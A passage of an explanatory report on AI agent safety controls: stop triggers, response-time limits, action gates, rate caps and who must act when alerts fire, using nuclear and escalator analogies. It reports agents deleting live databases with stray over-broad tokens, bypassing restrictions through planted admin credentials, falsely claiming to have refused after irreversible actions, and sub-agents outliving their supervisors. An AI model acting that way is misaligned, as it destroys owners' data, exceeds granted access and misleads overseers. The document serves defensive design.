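Most of the time is for diagnosis, and rarer faults are given more time for it. Lee and colleagues consider a flat 30-minute minimum too cautious. Their example is a break in a pipe that draws water from the reactor's cooling system. Korean safety analyses assumed that operators would do nothing about it for 30 minutes, while the analysis for the American design on which the Korean plants were modelled allowed for operator action after 10. The standard gives 7 or 14 minutes, depending on how common the break is judged to be. If the minimum is too long, the analysis has to assume that the leak continues for longer and does more damage than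 it probably would.

Lee and colleagues trace the standard's figures to measurements of operators in simulators. In 1995, the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety (ACRS) advised the NRC against relying on the standard, because its technical basis was not available for review, according to the committee's *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000). ANS now lists a 2019 edition of the standard, which it reaffirmed in 2024.

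Akintoye and Harrow report that the 2007 edition of EEMUA 191 recommended counting a process-plant alarm as a layer of protection only if operators have at least 20 to 30 minutes to respond. The current edition is the fourth, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). They also describe the design review under EEMUA 191 and its American counterpart, ISA-18.2, in which a team records each alarm's cause and consequence, what the operator should do and how long the operator has to do it. When Akintoye and Harrow applied the 20-to-30-minute minimum to three faults in a distillation unit, including the overheating compressor, all three left far too little time, so the alarms could still inform the operators but the designers could not count them as protection.

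### When a person may decide before the stop

None of these figures applies directly to AI agents. A manager who watches one refund agent has a simpler job than a reactor crew, and ONR itself accepts that some simple jobs need less than 30 minutes. Its example is a crane driver, who is already at the controls, gets a clear signal and always has the same thing to do, which is to stop the crane. The reasoning behind the minimum does carry over. A person may decide before the agent stops if four premises hold:

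1. The organisation knows how long the agent can run before the harm becomes intolerable.
2. Detection and enforcement leave some of that time unused.
3. A person can reach a decision in the time that is left, on a bad day as well as a good one.
4. The person's decision is better than the trigger's by enough to justify the harm done during the wait.

The first premise fails for an agent that can do all its damage in one step, such as deleting the only copy of a database. Its process safety time is zero, so any human decision has to come before the action. The premise holds for the refund agent because each refund costs $50 and the payment system counts the refunds.

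If the retailer is losing $1,000 a minute and can tolerate a loss of $20,000, it has 20 minutes. Detection and enforcement take 2.5 minutes, which leaves 17.5 for a manager who usually needs 13. If it can tolerate only $10,000, the manager has 7.5 minutes, so the agent has to be stopped before the manager decides.

The third premise needs evidence, and regulators have faulted nuclear plants for lacking it. After certain leaks, emergency pumps cool a reactor with water from a tank, and the staff must switch the pumps to another source before the tank runs low. NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) describes how the Salem plant in New Jersey changed this procedure on the assumption that its operators had 11.3 minutes. The NRC found that the plant had not justified the figure. Nobody had timed a crew handling the hardest case, in which a valve fails to close automatically, because the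 plant's simulator could not reproduce that failure. The analysis also left out plausible operator mistakes.

A retailer that times its manager on a quiet afternoon, with one alert and a working screen, would underestimate how long a response takes when several agents fail at once. Suppose that three refund agents share the faulty software and fail together. The manager acknowledges all three alerts after five minutes but can review only one agent at a time. The agents stop after 15.5, 25.5 and 35.5 minutes, so only the first stops within the 20-minute budget. The total loss is $76,500, compared with $46,500 for three separate incidents. Plant engineers call the extreme form of this problem an alarm flood. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) gives the example of more than ten alarms in ten minutes.

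The fourth premise is that people are unreliable under pressure. When the NRC considered in 1982 whether reactors should automate more of their emergency actions, it assumed that trained operators would fail about once in 100 times in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later on, while automatic controls would fail once in 10,000. NRC's *Item B-17*, which records these figures, describes the uncertainties in the analysis as very large. According to *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, a plant can ordinarily count an alarm that relies on an operator as cutting a risk by a factor of up to ten. A plant that claims more has to manage the alarm and the operator as a full safety system.

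The comparison makes automation look more reliable than it is when the trigger is a model's judgment. A pressure switch that fails once in 10,000 times is far more reliable than Claude Code's checking model, which let through 17% of real dangerous actions. The NRC's figures fit a trigger based on a count much better, but they cover only failures to act when action was necessary. They leave out false stops, which are the main drawback of an automatic rule when harmful actions are rare.

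People can also know things that the trigger does not measure. The retailer may have recalled a faulty kettle that morning, in which case the agent should be paying 20 refunds a minute. A manager who has heard about the recall can settle the question in seconds. American nuclear practice leaves room for such judgement. The paper that NRC staff annotated lists several reactor actions, such as shutting off the main coolant pumps after certain faults, that operators had approval to perform by hand in less than 15 minutes. In 2000 the NRC closed its inquiry into automation without adding any requirement, because it judged that better training, simulators and emergency procedures had dealt with the concern.

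Those operators rehearse a known response to a known fault. An organisation that wants its manager to decide within minutes should therefore make the decision as simple as it can, because a shorter limit alone only rushes the manager. A tired person can answer "Has anyone announced a recall today?" at 3 a.m., but may need an hour to answer "Is this agent behaving properly?"

### Stopping first and reviewing afterwards

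The retailer can also let the software pause the agent as soon as the trigger fires, and then give the manager the same 13 minutes to respond. This cuts the loss from $15,500 to $2,500. If the alarm was false, some customers wait a little longer for their money.

Reactors work in much the same way. The automatic system acts, and operators don't need to do anything for at least the next half hour. NRC welcomes an operator's ability to bring the plant to a safe condition, but does not accept it as a substitute for automatic protection of the plant's safety limits. ONR adds that operators may start a safety system early, but should not be able to switch it off while the signal that triggered it persists. Similarly, the retailer's manager could stop the agent before the software does, but acknowledging the alert would not cancel the automatic stop.

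Whether to pause first depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose that holding back honest refunds costs the retailer $10 a minute in complaints and staff time. Over 13 minutes, a pause saves $13,000 if the alarm is true and costs $130 if it is false. In general, pausing first is cheaper when

share of alarms that are true > cost of a false stop ÷ (cost of a false stop + harm prevented by a true one)

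For the retailer, the right-hand side is 130 ÷ 13,130, or about 1%, so even a trigger that is right only 2% of the time would justify an immediate pause.

Suppose an agent directs parcels in a warehouse, where a pause costs $500 a minute in missed deliveries and the suspected fault is a labelling error that costs $50 a minute to fix. The threshold here is about 91%, so a person should check the alarm before the agent is paused, unless nearly every alarm is true. A pause may also have a fixed cost, for example if a long calculation has to restart. This strengthens the case for a quick human check first, because even a very short false pause would incur the full fixed cost.

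### When the time runs out

If the retailer lets its manager decide first, it still needs a default for when the manager doesn't decide, and either default, shutting the agent down or leaving it running, can be wrong.

| Default on expiry | If the alarm was true | If the alarm was false |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stops | The loss ends shortly after the limit | Honest refunds wait until someone restarts the agent |
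| The agent carries on | The loss continues until someone acts | The agent works as normal |

An alarm that had a 5% chance of being true when it went off has about the same chance when the limit expires, because the manager's silence is no evidence about the agent. The decision therefore rests on the same comparison as an immediate pause. If the next person looks in after an hour, carrying on costs the retailer $60,000 when the alarm is true, and stopping costs it $600 when the alarm is false. If nobody looks in for eight hours, both figures are eight times as large, so the threshold for stopping is still about 1%. As long as both costs grow steadily, the retailer doesn't need to guess how long the silence will last. It should choose to stop, and the warehouse, with a threshold of 91%, should usually choose to carry on and alert someone else.

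An emergency can go unanswered for a long time even when people are present. Perez recounts that in February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button. A transit employee then stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. Any passer-by could have stopped the escalator, but nothing was set to happen if nobody did.

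The default also determines whether the formula gives a real maximum. If the refund agent stops automatically 13 minutes after the alert, and detection and enforcement take their usual 2.5 minutes, the retailer cannot lose more than $15,500. If the agent instead keeps running until the manager responds, the loss can exceed $15,500 when the manager takes longer than 13 minutes.

If managers learn that the software will stop the agent by default, they may let alerts expire, and every true alarm then costs $13,000 for a review that nobody carried out. The retailer can detect this by counting how many alerts expire unanswered. If most do, it should pause the agent as soon as an alert is raised.

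## Fast, slow, reversible and permanent actions

The refund agent loses money at a steady rate, so every minute cut from the response saves the same $1,000. Other agents do harm differently, and a single 15-minute limit would suit few of them. An agent that edits a product catalogue can spoil thousands of entries in 15 minutes, but if the catalogue keeps its old versions, someone can restore them the same day. An agent that deletes the customer database finishes in seconds, long before the limit expires. An agent that wrongly refuses four customers a day does almost no harm in 15 minutes, but the fault is hard to notice.

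### Speed and reversibility

An agent counts as fast here if it can do a lot in the time a person needs to respond. An action counts as reversible if the organisation can undo it, or compensate for its effects at a cost the organisation accepts.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. A full record of that state must exist, whoever the agent acts for must already have the power to write it back, and nobody outside can have seen or acted on the change. A published document fails the last condition even if the publisher takes it down within a minute, because somebody may have read it.

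| | Reversible | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Mass edits to a product catalogue | Deletion of a live database |
| Slow | A drift in decisions about customers | One large payment, or a publication |

Each case needs a different rule:

| Case | Response-time limit | Stop | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass edits | Automatic pause within a minute or two, then about an hour for a person to review | Pause, followed by restoring the old versions | Whoever is on duty for the catalogue |
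| Database deletion | None is short enough | No permission to delete, or a delay before the deletion takes effect | The administrator who issues the agent's credentials |
| Drift in decisions | About a working day, after a count over several weeks | Withdrawal of the power to refuse customers | The manager responsible for those decisions |
| Large payment | As long as the approver needs, with no payment until then | Action gate | Someone with authority to spend that sum |

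A check can wait until after an action if the action is reversible, and a person can do the check if the action is slow enough. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, similarly leaves low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules and sends irreversible actions and anything unusual to a person.

### Edits that can be rolled back

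Suppose the catalogue agent edits 300 entries a minute, and a faulty instruction makes it convert every measurement wrongly. A trigger that counts edits pauses it after two minutes, with 600 entries wrong. One command restores all 600, and would restore 6,000 just as easily. The remaining harm comes from customers who order the wrong size before the entries are restored, so the person on duty can take an hour to review the edits, and nobody else needs to be woken.

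Waiting an hour is safe only while nobody else is working on the same entries. Waghmare and Sufi had a program edit a file, had a second writer change a different paragraph, and then restored the copy saved at the start. The second writer's work disappeared in all four versions of the test. Merging the file's versions instead removed the program's edit and kept the second writer's. When both edits changed the same line, the merging software left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

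The catalogue's owner therefore has less time on a busy morning than at night. The pause could also lock the entries the agent has changed, so that nobody builds on them before the review.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

In April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs bookings and payments for car rental firms. PocketOS's founder, Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, gave its side through an employee, Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

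The agent was the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a test environment when it ran into a credential problem, which it tried to fix by deleting a volume (a unit of online storage) using a token (a digital key) it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to the whole account. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* gives the date of the deletion, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) gives the date of the recovery.

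| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 24 April, afternoon | One command deletes the live database and the backups on the same volume, in nine seconds |
| Within ten minutes | Crane alerts Railway's chief executive in a public post |
| More than 30 hours later | Railway still cannot say whether it can recover the data, and PocketOS is running on a three-month-old backup |
| 27 April | Crane announces that Railway has recovered the data |

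Ten minutes is a quick response for a person, but the data was already gone. Stopping the agent sooner might not have helped, because Railway's servers had accepted the command and could complete it without the agent. On Saturday morning, customers came to collect their rental cars, and the firms had no record of who they were.

Railway keeps its own backups at another site, out of its customers' reach. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes the same pattern in two other deletions, where the data was restored from somewhere the agent could not reach. In July 2025 an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a live database during a declared freeze on changes, and the platform's rollback restored it. In February 2026 an agent working for DataTalks.Club deleted the live database together with its automatic backups, and Amazon's support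 staff restored it a day later from an internal copy.

### When the harm is complete before the alert

No response-time limit could have prevented the loss at PocketOS, because a limit starts at an alert and the loss was complete before any alert. For an action like this, the rule has to apply earlier, by removing the agent's permission, delaying the action's effect, or putting an action gate in front of it.

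Removing the permission is the simplest remedy. Abdelwahab writes that Railway already offered tokens limited to one project or environment, although its website did not make the choice obvious. A token limited to the test environment should have stopped the agent from reaching the live database.

Restricting an agent's permissions can easily leave it able to destroy data. Kaya and colleagues gave small AI models tasks on nine database systems, with hazards hidden in most of them. In one set of trials, they followed each vendor's advice to restrict the agent's account to everyday work. This usually meant the agent could no longer delete a whole table but could still delete the rows in it. Permanent data loss decreased on six of the eight systems where the restriction applied, though the improvement was clear on only two.

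In 24 of 4,032 restricted trials, the agent got around the restriction by reading and using an administrator's credential that the experimenters had planted in a table. The PocketOS agent got its token in much the same way, so a company that removes a permission also has to search for stray credentials that would restore it.

Delaying a permanent action makes it reversible until the delay ends. Railway already held deletions made on its website for 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but deletion commands sent by a program took effect immediately. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that the 48-hour hold now covers both routes. If the hold had covered both in April, Crane's ten-minute response would have left nearly two days to undo the deletion. But the hold has to last longer than the longest period when nobody is watching. With a 48-hour hold, a deletion at the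 start of a four-day holiday would become permanent before anyone returned to work.

The same approach works for files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the original files until the user accepts them. In tests on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before, with fewer interruptions for the user. But holding back file changes does not help with a leaked password, because the leak cannot be undone.

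### Action gates

An action gate is a check that an action must pass before it goes ahead. Software outside the agent receives the request, compares it with a rule, and allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person. The agent has to wait for the decision.

An agent usually keeps working while a monitor reviews it. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a page for developers, describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions asynchronously. If the system finds a possible problem, it can block the rest of the conversation. By then an action may already have finished, and OpenAI warns that stopping a request does not undo the action. The company tells developers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

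OpenAI's coverage also depends on how a developer's program connects to the model. OpenAI can stop the conversation automatically for some requests, but for others it can only send an alert, and the agent continues unless the developer's software intervenes. The system does not check requests made through the Chat Completions interface. An alert that a request is paused confirms only that OpenAI has registered a block. The developer's program may still be carrying out the agent's earlier instructions, so it has to stop too.

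*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) includes sample wording for a gate on any action that permanently deletes files, database records or stored objects when it could have moved them to a recoverable trash. One version applies even if a comment in the command calls the files safe, which is sensible because the agent may have written the comment. But coding agents delete temporary files all the time, so sending every such request to a person would soon exhaust that person.

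A gate that refuses actions outright has its own drawback. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested a software gate that looks for a way to undo each action before allowing it. A hand-written list gives every undoing step a score between 0 (no way back) and 1 (full recovery), and a sequence of steps gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. The gate refuses any action that scores below 0.8.

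Kang and colleagues tested the gate with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The average task score improved in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. The gains were largest for weaker models at the airline, while one stronger model's score at the shop fell from 0.46 to 0.21. These scores measure completed tasks and don't count any harm the gate prevented. They still suggest that a company should refuse outright only the actions the agent never needs, and let a person decide on the rest.

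### A payment that cannot be recalled

Suppose an agent prepares three supplier payments a week, and one of them is for $80,000. The company may never recover the money once it is sent. With only three requests a week, a finance manager can read each one properly. The gate holds the payment and shows the manager the invoice, the payee and any recent change to the bank details. If the manager has not answered within a working day, the payment stays on hold and the request passes to a deputy.

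Whether a human check is worth its cost depends on the size of the action. Suppose each check uses $10 of the manager's time and catches every wrong payment. It pays for itself when

share of actions that are wrong > cost of one check ÷ harm from one wrong action

The right-hand side is one in 8,000 for the $80,000 payment and one in five for a $50 refund, so checking every refund by hand would make sense only if the agent got more than a fifth of them wrong. If the manager catches only half of the wrong payments, both thresholds double, but the check on the large payment is still cheap.

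Publishing needs a gate for the same reason. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), a catalogue of 199 agent incidents, attributes 27 to high-impact actions that a human process would have required someone to confirm or limit. In one case, coding agents posted internal screenshots to public code repositories under employees' accounts. Deleting the screenshots would not have removed the copies other people had made.

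The gate has to record what the agent actually did. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents recognise when not to act, found that some agents carried out an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. An owner who relied on the agent's closing message would believe the payment was still waiting.

Approval also gets worse as requests pile up, as the experiment with Claude Code's testers showed. Reid and colleagues recommend a maximum load for each reviewer, above which the company has to slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. They also suggest putting known bad requests into the queue to see whether reviewers catch them.

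### Setting a rate cap

When an agent's actions are small and frequent, a company can limit how many of them fit into the time it takes to respond. The exposure formula, turned round again, gives the rate:

rate cap = tolerable loss ÷ (harm per action × total minutes to stop)

The retailer can tolerate a loss of $1,000, and each wrong refund costs $50. With the manager's 15.5-minute response, the cap on refunds is 1,000 ÷ (50 × 15.5), or about 1.3 a minute. The automatic 2.5-minute response raises the cap to 8 a minute.

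A faster stop lets the retailer run its agent faster at the same risk, which matters on a busy day. If customers are owed five refunds a minute for an hour, an agent capped at eight a minute keeps up, but one capped at 1.3 pays about 78 of the 300 and leaves 222 people waiting. It would need almost three more hours to clear the queue, even if nobody else asked for a refund.

A cap can fail if it counts refunds over too long a period. Eight refunds a minute is 480 an hour, but a cap of "480 an hour" would let the agent pay all 480 in the first few minutes, at a cost of $24,000. The counting period should be no longer than the response time. For the automatic stop, the retailer would write the cap as "20 refunds in any 2.5 minutes".

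A rate cap works best when harm consists of many separate actions. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reports an allegation that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. A cap of 100 deletions in any minute would have limited the loss to at most 200 files. The same cap would not have protected PocketOS, because the agent there needed only one deletion to cause the harm.

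### Harm that builds from small acts

An agent can also do serious harm over weeks while staying well below every rate cap. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had its Claude model run a small office vending machine. The agent found suppliers and stocked drinks that people wanted, but it sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. The machine had lost money by the end of the month, although no single sale would have justified an emergency stop.

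With slow harm, the counting period matters more than the reaction time. Suppose an agent handles 200 refund claims a day and correctly refuses 10% of them. After an update it refuses 12%, so about four customers a day lose money they are owed. The company counts refusals and sets its threshold three standard deviations above the normal count, so chance alone will rarely set off the trigger.

| Counting period | Normal refusals | Threshold | Refusals with the fault | Chance that the count reaches the threshold |
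|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 20 | 33 | 24 | 4% |
| 5 days | 100 | 129 | 120 | 20% |
| 20 days | 400 | 457 | 480 | 87% |

A daily count will usually miss the fault, because 24 refusals in a day is ordinary. Over 20 days, the extra refusals stand out from normal variation, but by then the agent has wrongly refused about 80 people. If the manager reacted to the alert in a minute instead of a day, about four fewer people would be wrongly refused.

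The company still needs the daily count, which would immediately catch a sudden jump to 30%. It can also find the slow fault sooner by having someone reread a few decisions. If four of the day's 24 refusals are wrong, a random sample of ten will include at least one of them about nine times in ten. The reviewer still has to recognise the mistake, and a single wrong refusal does not prove that the agent has changed.

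The company should withdraw only the agent's power to refuse claims, passing doubtful ones to staff while the agent continues to approve the rest. The owner should be the manager who sets the refund policy, because an engineer on night duty could switch the agent off but couldn't tell whether 12% was too many.

These decisions are only partly reversible. The 80 wrong refusals are not marked, so someone has to reread all 480 to find them, and some of the customers will have gone elsewhere by then. A longer counting period makes the fault easier to detect but leaves more decisions to correct.

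### Agents that start other agents

If the refund agent can start sub-agents, the cap has to apply to the whole group's combined refunds. Ten sub-agents, each with its own cap of eight refunds a minute, could cost the retailer $1,000 in 15 seconds.

Stopping the first agent may also leave the others running. Reid and colleagues describe cases in which a supervising agent ends but the sub-agents it started keep running unseen. Their main remedy is recursive shutdown, in which the supervisor signals its sub-agents to stop when it stops. A supervisor that crashes may never send the signal, so it is safer for a separate program to keep a list of the group's members and stop them. That program should block new launches before it stops anything. Otherwise an agent could start a successor just before it ends, and the successor would not receive the order to stop.

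Reid and colleagues add two measures that limit the damage if sub-agents survive. The first is a limited lifespan, which automatically shuts an agent down after a set time. A sub-agent that pays eight wrong refunds a minute would still lose $12,000 in 30 minutes, and its lifespan would have to be 2.5 minutes to keep the loss to $1,000. A lifespan that short is practical only if another program keeps renewing it while all is well. The second measure is to prevent a sub-agent from running past its supervisor's time limit, because otherwise a chain of short-lived agents could keep running indefinitely.

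A population cap limits how many agents may exist at once. If every agent starts another each minute, a single agent becomes 1,024 in ten minutes. A cap of 20 halts the growth during the fifth minute. Reid and colleagues would also cap the group's computing resources and the rate at which it calls other services.

Similarly, if the software checks an agent's permission only at the start of a task, withdrawing that permission does not affect a task already under way. Reid and colleagues recommend checking again at every privileged action.

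### When reversibility is misjudged

All these rules depend on knowing in advance whether someone can undo an action, and people often get this wrong. PocketOS had backups, but they were on the same volume as the database. The agent's explanation afterwards was that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment.

Railway's staff made the opposite mistake, describing a type of deletion as permanent when it could be reversed. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asked for help after losing a volume on 13 April. An employee answered that a deletion sent by a program was immediate and permanent. Eleven days later, PocketOS lost its database through the same kind of deletion, and Railway recovered it.

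Waghmare and Sufi tested how well labels predict reversibility. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets a tool's maker attach hints such as "read-only" or "destructive". The researchers compared these hints with their own ratings of 481 tools, on a five-level scale from "no effect" to "irreversible". The hint and the rating differed for 118 tools, and for 33 of these the hint made the tool look safer than the rating did. For 20 tools, a company that followed the hints would have skipped an approval that the ratings required.

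Waghmare and Sufi's own ratings are uncertain too. One of them reviewed 148 tools with an AI system's help and agreed with the existing rating for only 75. When the ratings differed, the new one was nearly always more cautious. Some tools may have no single correct rating. For example, when Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab with unsaved text in a plain text box, they could recover the text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari.

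The same command can also be trivial or disastrous depending on its target. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes two agents that deleted tables from a company's live systems. The tables were temporary and the developers meant to rebuild them, so the deletions did no harm. But the company's controls would not have distinguished them from critical tables beforehand.

A company could avoid the worst mistakes by treating every doubtful action as permanent, but this would interrupt many harmless runs. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent runs through a gate that requests approval whenever undoing an action would take more than restoring a saved state. The gate requested approval 1,904 times in 1,209 harmless runs. Of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without an interruption.

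Testing recovery is better than guessing whether to label an action reversible or permanent. Kaya and colleagues set up the minimum backups that database vendors recommend, then ran a fixed list of destructive commands on four systems. The backups reversed every loss among the rows the researchers tracked. A company can run the same test on a copy of its own data and treat an action as permanent until someone has undone it.

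A test of whether an action is reversible has to use the same interface as the agent. In early April 2026, for example, PocketOS could have deleted a test volume on Railway's website, restored it the next day and concluded that deletions were reversible, even though the same command sent by a program took effect immediately.

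## Who must act when a trigger fires

Many of the rules so far depend on a person, such as the duty manager who reviews the refunds. A job title in a rule does not ensure that the person is awake, has a working login or feels entitled to interrupt a busy agent.

### Five conditions of ownership

To be the owner of a trigger in practice as well as on paper, someone has to meet five conditions:

1. They have a duty to act on this particular trigger, and they know it.
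2. They have the authority to stop the agent without asking anyone.
3. They have the means, such as a login that can revoke the agent's credentials.
4. They know enough to judge whether the alert is right.
5. The alert can reach them, and they can respond, within the time limit.

Suppose a retailer's agent orders stock from suppliers between midnight and 6 a.m. If its orders exceed $40,000 in any hour, about twice the usual amount, an alert goes out. One alert in five is caused by a real fault, which costs $50 a minute in cancellation fees. The rest have harmless causes, such as a promotion. A needless stop costs $600, because staff have to finish the orders by hand in the morning.

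Stopping the agent at every alert would cost an average of $480 per alert in needless stops. Letting it run for 15 minutes while a person checks costs an average of $150, plus the cost of that person's mistakes. So this agent, unlike the refund agent, should keep working during the check, and the retailer needs someone who can do the check at 1 a.m.

| Candidate | What they usually have | What they often lack |
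|---|---|---|
| The developer who built the agent | Knowledge of how it works | Any duty once the project ends, and news of tonight's promotions |
| The buyer who set its task | Knowledge of what it should order | A login that can stop it, and a phone that is on at 1 a.m. |
| The on-call engineer | A login and a phone that is on | Knowledge of whether the orders make sense, and authority to halt buying |
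| The executive who answers for the outcome | Authority | Time to deal with an alert within 15 minutes |

Any of them could be the owner if the retailer gave them what they lack. The engineer is probably the easiest to equip, with a list of promotions and written permission to halt buying. The executive is still accountable for whether the arrangement works, even if they never handle an alert.

Gaps like these seem to be common. Perez examined 1,213 recorded incidents of harm involving AI and found that nothing stopped the system in about 80% of them. In cases such as fraud and deepfakes where a stop had been possible, the missing element was usually clear authority to order one. For agents, it was usually the technical means to stop them. The proportions are rough because two AI models classified the incidents, often from reports with little detail.

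### The escalator at Davis station

Nobody met all five conditions in the February escalator accident in Somerville. Riders passed Steven McCluskey, who was trapped, for more than 20 minutes without pressing the stop button. Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026) reports that more than a dozen people passed him and that two briefly tried to help. The inspector in charge had started work at 4:45 a.m., shortly before McCluskey fell, and was going through the checklist for opening the station.

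The riders had the authority to stop the escalator, since the transit authority, the MBTA, lets anyone press the stop button in an emergency. The button was beside them and they could see a man on the ground, but they had no duty to act. The inspector was responsible for the station but apparently did not know that anything was wrong. Accounts differ on when someone first called for help. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* reports that the first emergency call came at about 18 minutes and brought the staff, whereas Infobae reports that nobody had contacted the emergency services when an employee stopped the escalator at 5:21.

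People who are allowed to stop a machine sometimes do so in time, even when nobody has assigned them the job. The same escalator caught another rider's clothing in July, and the person ahead pressed the stop button, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026). The rider escaped with a hand injury. By then the MBTA had run a campaign reminding people about the buttons, which may have helped. The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) describes a June accident in which passers-by also stopped an escalator in time.

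### What bystander research supports

Psychologists have studied this kind of inaction since the 1960s. Barleben and O'Mahony's *Bystander Effect* describes a 1968 experiment in which students heard what sounded like someone having a seizure over an intercom. They were slower to report it when they believed more people were listening. A 1981 review of such experiments found that about 75% of people helped when they were alone, compared with fewer than 53% in groups. The usual explanation is that each person expects somebody else to act.

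Even if that explanation is right, victims in a crowd may still get help. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in three countries. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them, and each additional bystander raised the odds of an intervention by about 10%. A larger crowd can be more likely to contain someone who helps, even if each person in it is less likely to do so.

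The bystander effect also depends on how clear the danger is. In an experiment reported by the British Psychological Society, people watched a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small and thin, 50% of those who were alone went to help, but only 6% of those who had company did. When he was large and the danger was obvious, 44% of those who were alone helped, as did 40% of those who had company. According to *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd*, a 2011 review of the field found that the effect disappears in violent or dangerous emergencies and can reverse.

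People can also be willing to help without pressing the right button. Philpot and colleagues counted calming gestures and practical help to an injured person as interventions. By that standard, the two riders who tried to help McCluskey intervened, even though the escalator kept moving.

None of these studies tested staff who receive software alerts, but an alert is usually closer to the ambiguous case than to the obvious one. "Order volume above threshold" does not look like an emergency. If the alert goes to a channel shared by twelve people, and each independently has a 6% chance of acting, the chance that anyone acts is 52%. One person who knows that nobody else will act is about as likely to do so. The retailer should therefore send the alert to one named person and state the loss so far in dollars.

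### Who may stop and who must

A good rule can let many people stop an agent while requiring one owner to act when a trigger fires. The owner may let the agent continue, but must record that decision. Riders at Davis station, by contrast, could stop the escalator, but none of them had to.

Perez describes a rule that California adopted for oil refineries after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery. It required employers to let any employee recommend a shutdown because of a safety hazard, and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. Federal law gives an ordinary employee only the right to refuse work that they reasonably believe could kill or seriously injure them. California's rule lets the people who may notice a danger first recommend a shutdown, but leaves the order to someone who knows how to shut the unit down safely.

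Letting more people stop an agent leads to more mistaken or malicious stops. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising the emergency stop buttons on its escalators because it feared pranks, and put up prominent signs only after an escalator strangled a rider. Any buyer or warehouse worker could be allowed to pause the stock agent, and the owner would then decide whether to let it continue. A prank would cost at most $600, and the log would record who paused the agent.

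People can also fail to act when they have a duty to. Pilots whose approach to a runway is unstable, for instance because the aircraft is too fast, have to abandon the landing and try again. They have the authority, controls and training to do so, yet Perez cites a finding that they do it in only about 3% of unstable approaches. They may expect to correct the problem before touchdown, and they usually land safely. The owner of the stock agent will also find that ignoring an alert is usually harmless, because four alerts in five are false.

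### Blame without control

Naming an owner also gives the organisation someone to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, uses the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how the worker closest to an automated system can take the blame for its failure despite having had little control. This protects the company, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the passengers.

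The five conditions partly answer this objection. An engineer who needs a director's permission to halt buying is not the owner, so the director should share the blame for any delay. But after an accident, an employer can always insist that its employee had everything necessary. The retailer should therefore record in advance who set the time limit, who approved the staffing and whether the owner has ever stopped the agent in a test.

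Owners also need protection when they stop an agent by mistake. A needless stop costs $600 and is attributed to the owner, while waiting usually turns out well, so owners have a reason to wait. A promise not to punish honest mistakes partly offsets this, though employees may not believe it until a colleague has relied on it. The promise could also lead an owner to stop the agent at every alert, which would cost $480 per alert and make the check pointless. The retailer can detect this pattern by reviewing several months of decisions together, without treating any one of them as misconduct.

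A default stop limits the loss when an owner sleeps through a real fault, a case that protection for mistaken stops doesn't address. If the alert comes at 1 a.m. and the agent runs until staff arrive at 6 a.m., the fault costs the retailer $15,000. If the software stops the agent after 15 minutes, and the stop takes another 30 seconds to work, the fault costs $775, a loss the retailer had already agreed to accept.

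### Rare alarms and absent people

Perez summarises research showing that people's attention fades when they watch a process that rarely needs intervention. Some people also defer to a machine's mistakes, and others overrule its correct decisions. An owner who had to watch the stock agent's orders all night would probably miss the one hour in a month when they went wrong.

The retailer can leave the watching to software and call the owner only when the trigger fires, but it still has to make sure someone answers. The night shift alone takes 42 hours a week, so it needs at least two people, plus a third to cover holidays. Staffing the role around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or at least five people working 40-hour weeks once holidays are counted. A small shop that cannot afford this could run the agent only while someone is on duty, or accept automatic stops at night.

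A deputy helps less when the same problem can keep both the owner and the deputy from answering. If the owner answers nine alerts in ten, and the deputy answers nine in ten of the rest, one alert in 100 goes unanswered. If one alert in 20 also comes when neither can answer, because the company's phone system is down or both are in the same meeting, about six in 100 go unanswered. The deputy should use a different phone network and work somewhere else, and the default still has to cover alerts that neither person answers.

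### Checks that people cannot perform

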